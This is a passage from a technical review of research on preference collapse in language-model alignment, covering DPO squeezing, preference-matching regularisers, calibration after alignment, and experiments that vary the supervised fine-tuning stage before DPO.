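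During DPO, the margin between chosen and rejected answers grew as intended. But the probabilities of nearly all the tracked answers eventually fell, including the chosen ones, and they fell faster when DPO started from ten passes of SFT than from one. The probabilities of rephrased chosen answers fell more slowly than those of rephrased rejected answers, so the preference data had some effect on similar texts.

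To find where the missing probability had gone, the researchers added up the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in a chosen answer. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes of DPO. For comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers from about −130 to −90. During DPO, the model became much more certain of its next token while giving less probability to the answers people had chosen.

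This is good evidence of growing certainty, though it doesn't show that push-down updates caused all of it. The total also doesn't correspond to any text the model would write, because each token follows the words of the chosen answer rather than the model's own previous choices. The experiments didn't measure divided preferences or the range of opinions in the models' answers. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, says the experimental support is limited to medium-sized datasets and models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

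*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats squeezing as another name for likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen answer's probability, but the two differ. Squeezing concentrates probability on the outputs that were already most likely, whereas a chosen answer can also lose probability to many different alternatives, which would increase variety.

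### Training on the rejected answers first

If squeezing is worst when the rejected answer is very unlikely, making that answer more likely before DPO begins should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers. They trained Qwen1.5-1.8B on 5,000 HH-RLHF pairs, with two passes of SFT, and then ran DPO with the same settings as for a model whose SFT had used only the chosen answers. Two language models judged the answers to 1,000 test questions, leaving out answers that had degenerated into repetition. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the model whose SFT included rejected answers:

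| Passes of DPO | Judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The model was slightly worse before DPO, as expected after training on answers that people had rejected. After DPO it was better at every stage, although the size of the improvement differed between the two judges. The tracked answers also lost probability more slowly, and the model's next-token predictions were less confident at the end.

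The extra SFT data made the model more confident by the researchers' own measure. Before DPO, its log-probability for the most likely next tokens was higher than the ordinary model's, which they attribute to the additional training. The result therefore doesn't prove that a less confident supervised model leads to a better aligned one. The extra data also moved the rejected answers from an unlikely region to a likely one, so DPO's first updates pushed down some of the model's most likely outputs. But it doubled the number of SFT examples too, and a control with the same number of additional chosen answers would have helped to separate the effects of these two changes.

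The remedy may also make misranked pairs harder to correct. Training on a rejected answer raises its probability under the reference model and so lowers the reference margin. More pairs could then start out misranked, and DPO's weight on them would fade before their ranking changed. Because squeezing is worst when the supervised model gives the rejected answer too little probability, and premature satisfaction sets in when it gives that answer too much, no single adjustment to the model's confidence is certain to reduce both.

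### Softened SFT in a vision-language model

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, tried to limit squeezing at both stages in a model that writes captions for images. They used Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model than those in Ren and Sutherland's experiments. The SFT stage had an added penalty meant to keep the model from dismissing incorrect captions too early. The preference stage used a version of DPO that reduces the rejected caption's influence when the model already finds it unlikely:

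$$c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar{\ell}(y_l) - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\bar{\ell}(y_l)$ is the rejected caption's average log-probability per token, and $c$ multiplies that caption's term in the DPO loss. With the default settings ($\ell_{\text{floor}} = -3$ and $\tau = 1$), a rejected caption that averages −1 keeps 88% of its influence, and one that averages −6 keeps about 5%.

To test the softened SFT alone, the researchers trained one model with it and another with ordinary SFT, both on about 85,000 caption examples, and measured the entropy of their predictions on 1,000 other examples. Entropy dropped steeply under ordinary SFT and stayed higher under softened SFT. The model trained with softened SFT also produced captions closer to those written by people.

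The published formula doesn't explain this result. Its penalty is

$$\lambda \max\big\{0,\; C - \mathbb{E}[-\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)]\big\}$$

where $y^-$ is an incorrect caption. This is positive when incorrect captions are too likely, so it pushes their probability down, the opposite of the stated aim. Either the formula contains a sign error or the higher entropy had some other cause.

The full method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, compared with 137.2 for plain DPO. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the softened SFT, because the paper gives two different starting points for plain DPO. The gain would come entirely from the new preference loss if plain DPO started from the softened supervised model, but from both changes if it started from ordinary SFT.

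In one ablation, replacing the softened SFT with ordinary SFT while keeping the new preference loss lowered the score from 142.6 to 138.9. This suggests that the supervised stage affects the final result, but doesn't show that it would with plain DPO. Another ablation replaced the variable factor $c$ with a constant and scored 141.5. If the constant was 1, this was softened SFT followed by plain DPO, but Zhang and colleagues give both 0.7 and 1.0 as examples and don't say which one produced the score.

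Image captions are also a poor test of preference collapse. GPT-4o created the rejected captions by introducing small errors into correct ones, so there was no minority preference to preserve, and certainty that the rejected captions were wrong would have been justified.

### When the reference model's variance shrinks

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) had already found a related problem in robotics-style control tasks, described in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. They studied systems that first learn to imitate an expert and then improve by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitator. The imitator corresponds to the supervised model and is also trained to maximise the probability of example behaviour.

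In these tasks an action is a continuous quantity, such as the force on a joint, and the imitator predicts a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$. The reference model's contribution to the gradient depends on

$$\nabla_a \log \pi_0(a) = -\frac{a - \mu_0}{\sigma_0^2}$$

Halving the standard deviation quadruples the gradient that pulls an action at a fixed distance from the mean back towards the imitator. This gradient grows without limit as the variance approaches zero.

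Rudner and colleagues found that this variance does collapse in neural networks trained on expert demonstrations. It fell almost to zero in situations far from any demonstration, where it should have been highest. Reinforcement learning then became slow and unstable, because the penalty pulled the system towards confident predictions that were often poor. Setting a minimum variance would stop the gradient from exploding, but they argue that the penalty would still pull the system towards bad predictions. They instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, and the resulting systems learned much better.

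The explosion itself doesn't carry over to language models, which choose from a finite set of tokens. For two answers, the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the model's log-odds $m$ is

$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{KL}}}{\partial m} = p(1-p)\,(m - m_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p$ is the model's probability of tea. Suppose the model currently gives tea 50%. With a reference model that gives tea 1%, the gradient is 1.15. With one that gives tea one in a million, it is 3.45. The reference model's variance, which for two answers is the product of their probabilities, has shrunk by a factor of about 10,000, yet the pull has only tripled. The normal distribution's formula would have made it about 10,000 times as strong. Log-probabilities do add up over the tokens of a long answer, so the pull can still become large, but it grows in proportion to the reference margin and not to the inverse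 of the variance.

DPO differs even more, because the reference model affects its gradient only through the weight $\omega$. This weight can't exceed 1, so even an extreme reference margin can't make the gradient explode. On a misranked pair, the gradient instead becomes too small.

The finding about unfamiliar situations may be more relevant, because a supervised model could also be too certain on prompts unlike its training examples. The KL penalty would then preserve certainty that no data support. But the collapse may be much milder in language models, since they begin SFT with broad knowledge from pretraining, whereas the imitators in the control systems learned from a small set of demonstrations.

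## The first experiments and what they measured

In May 2024, Xiao and colleagues tested their argument about the KL penalty on two small open models from Meta, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. They measured how one-sided the supervised models were, then trained them further with the ordinary KL penalty and with their own remedy. These experiments are the original evidence for preference collapse, but answer length may explain much of the results.

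### The design

Xiao and colleagues used full-hh-rlhf, a version of the HH-RLHF comparisons with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test examples. They split the data at random, using 20% for SFT, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that samples answers from the current model and adjusts the model in small steps to raise the scores of its answers. The experiments therefore test RLHF and not DPO, whose updates behave differently.

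The researchers stopped training each reward model early to prevent overfitting. They mainly used β = 1, as their theory requires, and also tried 0.5 and 0.1.

### Extreme preferences between two answers

For each prompt, the researchers generated two answers and calculated how the reference model divides its probability between them:

$$p_{\text{ref}}(y_1) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

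Xiao and colleagues compared the reference model's preference for an answer with the reward model's preference for the same answer, $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$. With both Llama and OPT, the reference model's values clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward model's were spread over the whole range. They concluded that preference collapse occurs in practice.

This measurement covered the supervised models before any preference optimisation. It also compares log-probability differences with rewards. The two respond very differently to length, because log-probability differences add up over an answer's tokens, whereas a reward is a single score.

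Suppose that the log-probability of each token varies with a standard deviation of 1 nat (the unit of a natural logarithm), independently of the other tokens. The log-probability of a 200-token answer then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14, and the difference between two independent answers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{400} = 20$. A split of 99 to 1 requires a difference of $\log 99 \approx 4.6$, so about 82% of pairs will have a more extreme split than 99 to 1. This falls to about 65% for 50-token answers and about 30% for ten-token answers.

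Most pairs of the model's answers would have extreme probability ratios even if it recommended tea in half of its answers and coffee in the other half, with highly varied wording, so this calculation does not imply that the model is one-sided. Differences in length make the ratios even more extreme.

Xiao and colleagues suspected this themselves. They wrote that the exact cause was unclear to them, but that some evidence pointed to varying lengths.

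The extreme ratios are real, and under the log-odds rule an aligned model inherits them for each pair of texts. But they don't show that an opinion is missing from the model's answers. Researchers could test for that by sampling many answers to a prompt and counting how many recommend each drink, or by using prompts that call for a one-word answer.

### The preference-matching regulariser

Xiao and colleagues then asked what the penalty would have to be for the best solution to match people's preferences exactly. They replaced the KL penalty with an unknown function $R$ of an answer's probability:

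$$\max_\pi \sum_y \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) + R(\pi(y))\big]$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, which introduces a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. At the maximum, every answer satisfies

$$r(y) + R(\pi(y)) + \pi(y)\,R'(\pi(y)) + \lambda = 0$$

A model that matches preferences has $\pi(y) = e^{r(y)} / \sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}$, which means that $r(y)$ equals $\log \pi(y)$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives a condition that $R$ must satisfy at every probability:

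$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = -\log \pi + \text{constant}$$

Integrating and dividing by $\pi$ gives

$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ add the same total to the objective whatever the model does, so they don't affect the solution. Only $-\log \pi$ matters, and its average is the entropy of the model's answers.

With tea and coffee, the reward for tea is 0.85 and the reward for coffee is 0. At a 70/30 split, tea earns a bonus of $-\log 0.7 = 0.36$ and coffee earns $-\log 0.3 = 1.20$. Both totals come to about 1.20, so the model gains nothing by moving probability from one to the other. This split is optimal only if the weight on the bonus is exactly 1. With a weight of 2, the best solution gives tea 60%.

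This definition of matching treats every text as a separate answer. Suppose that 70% of people prefer tea to coffee, that there are ten times as many ways to recommend tea as to recommend coffee, and that the rewards depend only on the drink. A model that matches preferences text by text would recommend tea about 96% of the time. Even a perfect match therefore does not guarantee that a model expresses each opinion as often as people hold it.

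Xiao and colleagues also offer a version of their regulariser for preference models other than Bradley-Terry, but it doesn't hold in general. The proof treats a scaling factor as an additive constant, which is valid only when preferences depend on the exponential of the reward. If preferences were proportional to rewards, for example, rewards of 7 and 3 should produce a 70/30 split, but the published regulariser would give the first answer 100%.

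### Why the plain version failed

In practice, this regulariser produced unnatural text. Xiao and colleagues measured this with perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, which is lower when a model predicts text better. OPT's perplexity was about 2,344 with the new regulariser and about 7 with the KL penalty. The gap was smaller for Llama, at 7.15 against 5.48, but some of its answers broke off mid-sentence, and one repeated the word "thank" over and over.

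As in SFT, an entropy bonus rewards nonsense as well as sensible text, and here almost every possible string of tokens is nonsense. Llama's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $e^{207}$ strings of 20 tokens. For one fluent answer to be as probable as all of those strings combined, its reward would have to be about 207 higher than theirs. A gap of 4.6 already corresponds to a 99% preference, and the reward model never learned to score random strings.

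However, random strings seldom repeat a word, so the best solution would not produce endless repetition. The training itself probably went wrong as well.

### The conditional version

To keep the text readable, Xiao and colleagues brought the reference model back as a filter. If the reference model gives an answer at least a threshold probability, the answer earns the entropy bonus. If not, the KL penalty applies to it as before:

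$$R(y) = \begin{cases} -\log \pi(y) & \text{if } \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \ge \kappa \\[4pt] -\log \dfrac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} & \text{if } \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) < \kappa \end{cases}$$

Xiao and colleagues call the threshold α, but it is κ here because α already stands for the entropy weight in soft preference learning. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$ if it is above the threshold, and to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)}$ if it is below. They proved that the model then matches preferences among the answers above the threshold.

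That guarantee doesn't cover a choice between an answer above the threshold and one below it. With β = 1, κ = 0.3 and 70% of people preferring tea, the two methods give these probabilities of tea:

| Tea in the reference model | KL penalty | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 44% | 37% |
| 40% | 61% | 70% |
| 60% | 78% | 70% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The conditional version works perfectly when the reference model is fairly balanced. When the reference model gives one drink a probability of 1% or 99%, the less likely drink falls below the threshold, and the result is almost the same as with the KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, none of which would help an answer that starts at 1%. Their remedy therefore does almost nothing to correct the worst cases of inherited bias on a prompt with two short answers.

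A typical 100-token answer has a probability far below 0.1, so if the threshold applied to whole answers, hardly any would pass, and the method would reduce to the ordinary KL penalty. The results differ substantially from those with the KL penalty, so the code must have applied the threshold to individual tokens. The proof then covers only pairs of answers in which every token passes, and such pairs will be rare in long texts.

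### The results

The main measure was preference matching divergence. For two answers to the same prompt, it is the KL divergence of the language model's two-answer probabilities from the reward model's, averaged over the test prompts. Zero means perfect agreement. The table shows selected runs, with length in tokens and divergence from the reference model in the last column.

| Model | β | Method | Matching divergence | Length | Perplexity | Entropy | KL from reference |
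|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | KL penalty | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | κ = 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | κ = 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | κ = 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | KL penalty | 1.53 | 131 | 5.48 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | κ = 0.3 | 1.37 | 246 | 5.74 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
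| OPT-1.3B | 1 | KL penalty | 1.17 | 89 | 6.64 | 1.84 | 0.00 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | κ = 0.5 | 0.89 | 241 | 6.78 | 1.57 | 0.03 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | KL penalty | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 | 0.02 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | κ = 0.5 | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 | 0.04 |

The conditional version had a lower matching divergence than the KL penalty in all 18 comparisons that Xiao and colleagues report, which cover two models, three values of β and three thresholds. They highlight improvements of 29% for Llama at β = 1 and 41% for OPT at β = 0.1. With the best threshold for each model and β, the improvement ranged from 13% to 41%. The conditional version's perplexity was also higher in all 18, though only slightly at κ = 0.5.

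If the reward model's preferences were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a language model that was certain about every pair but picked the preferred answer at random would have a divergence of 1. A model that treated every pair as a tie would have a divergence of 0.31. All of Llama's scores are above 1, even with the remedy, so either Llama tended to favour answers that the reward model rated lower, or the reward model's preferences were more extreme than an even spread. Length could explain the former, because language models give shorter texts higher probability and the reward model may have rated longer ones higher.

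### Longer answers and lower entropy

The remedy roughly doubled the length of the answers, and at low thresholds nearly all of them seem to have reached a limit of about 256 tokens. This follows from the method, which does not penalise tokens whose reference probability is above the threshold. The ordinary KL penalty multiplies an answer's weight in the best solution by the reference probability of every extra token. A hundred extra tokens with a reference probability of 0.9 each would therefore make an answer about 38,000 times as likely under the remedy as under the KL penalty.

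Longer answers may also have improved the matching score directly. If almost every answer stops at the same limit, two answers to a prompt have similar lengths. At 1 nat per token, a 50-token difference in length changes the log-probability ratio by 50. Between two answers of 254 tokens each, the ratio would vary randomly with a standard deviation of only about 23 under the earlier assumptions. The paper doesn't specify which model wrote the pairs for this measurement. If each model wrote its own, part of the improvement could come from the answers being closer in length, without any change in the opinions they express.

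Entropy fell in all 18 comparisons, which is surprising for a method built around an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the model on outputs that pass it, and the formula supports this. If one token has a reference probability of 0.5 and ten others have 0.05 each, setting κ = 0.3 with equal rewards raises the likely token's probability to 67% and lowers the entropy from 1.84 to 1.40. In these experiments, a closer match to the reward model's preferences came with less varied choices of the next token.

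The paper defines entropy and KL divergence for whole answers, but the numbers make sense only per token. If the entropy of a whole answer were 1.05, two answers to the same prompt would be identical at least 35% of the time. Identical answers have equal probabilities, so many pairs would be at exactly 0.5, not near 0 or 1.

Multiplying entropy per token by answer length gives about 113 nats per answer for Llama with the KL penalty and about 201 with κ = 0.3. The remedy therefore reduced variety per token but probably increased it per answer. Neither figure measures variety of opinion, because answers can get longer and still all recommend tea.

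### How far the models moved

The models trained with the KL penalty barely changed. Llama's divergence from its supervised model at β = 1 was 0.01 per token, or about 1 nat for a whole answer, and OPT's rounded to zero. Their matching scores therefore mainly reflect the supervised models. The scores are consistent with the claim that a strong penalty preserves the supervised model's preferences, but they would look the same if training had done very little.

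At smaller β, the models should have moved much further from the reference model. If rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the exact solution has a divergence of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$ from the reference model, so reducing β from 1 to 0.1 would multiply the divergence by 100. Llama's divergence rose only to about 7 nats per answer. Real rewards are not exactly normal, but training at β = 0.1 probably stopped well short of the solution. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about what happens at the β values developers typically use, between 0.01 and 0.1.

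Xiao and colleagues describe early stopping as a partial cure for the bias because it keeps the model from reaching a biased target. Early stopping does limit how much training amplifies majority preferences, but it also keeps the model closer to its supervised starting point. If the supervised model is overconfident, early stopping can preserve that overconfidence.

The experiments show that changing the penalty changes how well a model agrees with its reward model about pairs of long texts. They can't show that overconfidence from SFT made the final models worse, because each base model had only one supervised version and no run compared a more confident supervised model with a less confident one.

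### A link to poor calibration

Some of the same researchers later connected preference collapse to another known side effect of alignment. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, studied models that answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error, which sorts $N$ questions into bins $B_m$ by the model's confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

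$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

Four aligned models had errors between 14.2% and 20.1%, mostly because they were overconfident. Answer length can't be the cause, since each answer is one letter. The researchers argue that preference training leads models to put too much probability on one of two answers, and that the models then do the same with the four options of a multiple-choice question.

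To reduce the errors, they gave each model more supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the correct letters for 3,000 questions, then tested it on 2,000 others from the same sources. The errors fell to between 2.4% and 6.5%, and accuracy rose slightly in all four models. Adjusting the sampling temperature reduced the errors less, to between 6.0% and 11.3%. As in the survey experiment by Skobelev and colleagues, SFT on suitable data made models less overconfident.

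The connection to preference collapse still rests on analogy. The study didn't vary the supervised model or test whether models with more extreme preferences were also worse calibrated. It also defines preference collapse more loosely, as giving the chosen answer a larger share than people's preferences justify, which a small β can cause even with a balanced reference model. Calibration concerns whether an answer is correct, so a perfectly calibrated model could still fail to reflect a minority's taste in drinks.

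The choice of models also limits the conclusions. The researchers selected these four partly because they were badly calibrated, and they found that Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B was reasonably well calibrated. They class Vicuna-7B as an RLHF model, but they describe only fine-tuning on about 125,000 user-shared conversations. If that was its only training after pretraining, its 14.2% error can't come from preference optimisation, and SFT would be a more likely cause.

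### Whether matching preferences is the right aim

The case for preference matching is clearest when someone uses a model to learn what people want. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The right decision may depend on whether customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and a model that outputs only the majority view doesn't show the split. They also cite Santurkar and colleagues, who found that language models often assign more than 99% of the probability to the dominant opinion.

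Xiao and colleagues require matching only on questions of opinion, partly because the reward model may not generalise well to every prompt.

Matching less clearly helps a person who just wants a drink. Suppose everyone gets one unit of satisfaction from their preferred drink and none from the other. A model that always suggests tea satisfies 70% of people. One that suggests tea 70% of the time and coffee 30% of the time, without knowing who is asking, satisfies 58%. Coffee drinkers do better under matching, but they still get the wrong suggestion 70% of the time. Asking people what they like would serve both groups better than any fixed split.

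Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this kind of standard. They give each user separate preferences and ask whether the aligned model satisfies users on average, which they call a minimal requirement when people differ. Average satisfaction also depends on how strongly people feel. If coffee drinkers got three units from coffee, always suggesting coffee would give an average of 0.9, compared with 0.7 for always suggesting tea and 0.76 for the 70/30 split. A policy that always gives the same answer can always achieve the highest average, so by this standard one-sidedness isn't necessarily a fault, as long as the model favours the answer with the highest average satisfaction.

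RLHF doesn't always reach that goal either. Gölz and colleagues showed that the average satisfaction it achieves can fall short of the best possible by a factor that grows exponentially with a parameter of the Bradley-Terry model. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* argues that, when RLHF uses clipped rewards, this severe loss comes from a mismatch between the distribution that generated the preference data and the reference model, rather than from the method itself. The choice of reference model therefore matters even to people who reject preference matching as a goal.

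A separate objection concerns whose preferences the model should match. Penn DBEI presents the research as a step towards models that better reflect the values of all users, but a reward model learns only from the people who compared the answers. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* argues that no single set of values is both uncontroversial and detailed enough for developers to align a model to. Labellers are also not a random sample of the public. *Desired behaviors* notes that OpenAI screened the InstructGPT labellers for their ability to detect and respond to sensitive content, and sees this selection as an early, implicit form of alignment with the researchers' own judgement.

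Xiao and colleagues accept that a labelling team may not represent the range of human preferences, and propose better data and reward models to address this. Their regulariser can't correct this bias. If 90% of the labellers prefer tea but only 70% of the public does, a model that matches its reward model perfectly will suggest tea 90% of the time.

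## Experiments that change the supervised stage

If overconfidence from SFT harms later training, changing only the supervised stage should change the final model. Several teams have run similar experiments, usually to raise benchmark scores rather than to look for preference collapse. Two examples are Ren and Sutherland's SFT on both the preferred and rejected answers, and the softened SFT for image captions, but both changed more than the supervised model's confidence.

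### What a decisive test needs

A fair comparison needs two supervised models that write equally good answers but differ in confidence. Otherwise, one final model may be better only because it started from a better supervised model. One way to make such a pair is to multiply a single supervised model's logits by a positive constant. The most likely token at each position stays the same, so both versions write identical text when they always choose that token, but one is more confident. None of the experiments described here did this.

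Both models also need the same preference data. Developers often sample the answers for preference pairs from the supervised model, so changing SFT can change the pairs too.

β needs retuning for each model because its best value depends on the reference model. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) showed how much this can matter in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They ran DPO from a supervised Mistral-7B and changed only the reference model, to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a stronger model built on the same base. They measured the result on AlpacaEval 2.0, using a win rate adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers.

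| β | Supervised model as reference | Stronger model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 19.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 17.2% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 15.3% |

The stronger reference is 5.6 points better at β = 0.1 but only 0.9 points better at β = 0.01. Its best result is 20.3%, at β = 1, so the two references differ by 4.0 points when each is at its best setting. A study that tests two supervised models at a single β could easily overstate or understate the difference between them.

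A stronger model wasn't always a better reference. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the strongest model in the study, but using it as the reference for Mistral-7B gave at most 15.4%, less than using Mistral's own supervised model. For Tulu-2-7B, which derives from Llama 2, the Llama reference helped slightly, while the Mistral reference left the model worse than before DPO. Liu and colleagues concluded that the reference has to be compatible with the model in training, but they had no measure of compatibility and didn't compare the models' confidence.

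Finally, a decisive test has to measure more than win rate, because collapse can raise a model's win rate. Suppose 70% of judges prefer tea to coffee, and one model always suggests tea while another suggests tea 70% of the time and coffee otherwise. When both suggest tea, each wins half the time. When the second model suggests coffee, the first wins 70% of the time. The first model therefore wins 56% of all comparisons. Detecting the collapse requires sampling many answers and counting how often each drink appears.

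### A lower learning rate before DPO

In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) lowered the SFT learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from the usual $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for Llama-3-8B and $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for Mistral-7B. They trained both models on UltraChat-200K, a set of example conversations, and then on UltraFeedback preference pairs with the usual DPO settings, including β = 0.01.

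The table gives scores before and after DPO. Arena-Hard is a win rate on difficult user requests. MT-Bench rates short conversations out of 10, and the table includes MT-Bench scores from two judges.

| Model | SFT learning rate | Stage | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval, unadjusted | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo | MT-Bench, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Usual | SFT | 5.8% | 3.7% | 2.7% | 5.9 | 6.8 |
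| Llama-3-8B | Usual | DPO | 17.3% | 14.2% | 19.7% | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Lower | SFT | 6.3% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Lower | DPO | 19.4% | 16.2% | 21.1% | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Usual | SFT | 5.7% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Usual | DPO | 15.6% | 12.5% | 11.7% | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Lower | SFT | 6.7% | 3.7% | 3.1% | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Lower | DPO | 21.5% | 16.7% | 21.6% | 6.5 | 7.0 |

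The largest length-adjusted gain was Mistral's, from 15.6% to 21.5%. Before DPO, the lower learning rate had improved the same score by only one point, so most of the difference appeared during preference optimisation. Results with SimPO were less consistent. Llama's length-adjusted score rose from 23.5% to 28.5%, but Mistral's Arena-Hard score fell from 22.6% to 14.9%.

For the usual learning rate, Wang and colleagues tested models released by the SimPO team; they trained the other models themselves. They evaluated both groups in the same way, but differences in training software could account for part of the gain.

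A lower learning rate also changes two things at once. The model fits the examples less tightly, which should leave it less confident, and its parameters stay closer to those of the pretrained model. The researchers favoured the second effect as the explanation. They derived the SFT loss from a broader objective that includes a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. In the version that yields ordinary SFT, the pretrained model's probabilities enter only as a constant, so they have no effect on the gradient. The researchers intended smaller updates to make up for this missing restraint.

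They also tried two losses that keep this restraint. One, based on the Pearson χ² divergence, maximises

$$u - \frac{u^2}{4}, \qquad u = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{pre}}(y \mid x)} + \Delta V$$

where $\pi_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model and $\Delta V$ is a correction computed from the logits. The derivative with respect to $u$ is $1 - u/2$. The push on an example answer therefore fades as its probability rises above the pretrained level, stops at $u = 2$ and then reverses. The other loss, based on the squared Hellinger distance, has the derivative $1/(1+u)^2$, which fades but doesn't reverse.

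With Mistral, both losses produced slightly weaker supervised models, scoring 6.2% and 6.5% against 6.7% for ordinary SFT at the lower learning rate. After DPO, they scored 23.1% and 23.6%, against 21.5% for the model that started from ordinary SFT. Llama showed the same pattern with smaller gains, though its Arena-Hard score fell slightly with the Hellinger loss. A better supervised model therefore isn't always a better starting point for DPO. But these losses limit confidence in the examples by keeping the model close to its pretrained probabilities, so the results don't show which of the two explanations is correct. The researchers also didn't measure how concentrated any of the models were.

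Another experiment gives less reason to worry about long SFT. DPO runs started from checkpoints saved at different points in one SFT run. Results improved quickly over roughly the first 150 SFT steps and then levelled off, although more SFT should have made the model more confident.

### Clipped updates before DPO

A closer match to the decisive test comes from Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Their method borrows a safeguard from PPO that limits how far a token's probability can rise in one round of updates. For a target token with current probability $\pi_\theta$ and probability $\pi_{\text{old}}$ under a recent copy of the model, training maximises

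$$\min\big(\rho,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

When the ratio $\rho$ exceeds $1 + \epsilon$, the token's gradient becomes zero until the method refreshes the old copy. With $\epsilon = 0.28$, a token that starts at 10% can reach about 12.8% before its gradient becomes zero.

The limit mainly slows the learning of tokens to which the old copy gave a low probability. If the old copy already gives a token a probability above 78%, that probability can't rise by another 28%, so the clip never applies. The method therefore doesn't directly stop the model from becoming almost certain of tokens it already strongly favours.

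The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the chosen answers in UltraFeedback, using ordinary SFT, clipped SFT, or clipped SFT for twice as many steps. They then ran DPO on each resulting model. The entropy of the model's predictions fell in steps under ordinary SFT but not under clipped SFT, and they took this stepwise fall as a sign of overfitting.

| Supervised stage | AlpacaEval before DPO | AlpacaEval after DPO | Arena-Hard before DPO | Arena-Hard after DPO |
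|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 12.2% | 17.0% | 17.9% | 26.5% |
| Clipped SFT, twice the steps | 12.0% | 19.3% | 17.4% | 30.2% |
| Clipped SFT | 11.8% | 23.3% | 11.4% | 36.4% |

The models in the first two rows have almost the same quality before DPO, so a better start can't explain the difference afterwards. The shorter clipped run began with a much lower Arena-Hard score but finished with the best results. Zhu and colleagues connected this pattern to Xiao and colleagues' argument that near-certainty after SFT leads to preference collapse.

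This is the best DPO evidence that the supervised stage matters as the argument implies. The models had similar quality and used the same preference dataset, but differed in measured entropy. However, judged quality doesn't measure minority preferences, and the comparison used only one base model. The squeezing effect could also explain the result. The SFT examples were the chosen answers from the DPO pairs, so ordinary SFT could have left the rejected answers relatively unlikely before DPO began.

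The same paper has some evidence that a model can stay close to its starting point and still become more confident. In separate experiments on maths, the researchers added a KL penalty to ordinary SFT, which discourages the model from moving away from the original. Entropy still dropped after each pass through the data, at least at the penalty strength they used.

### More epochs before DPO

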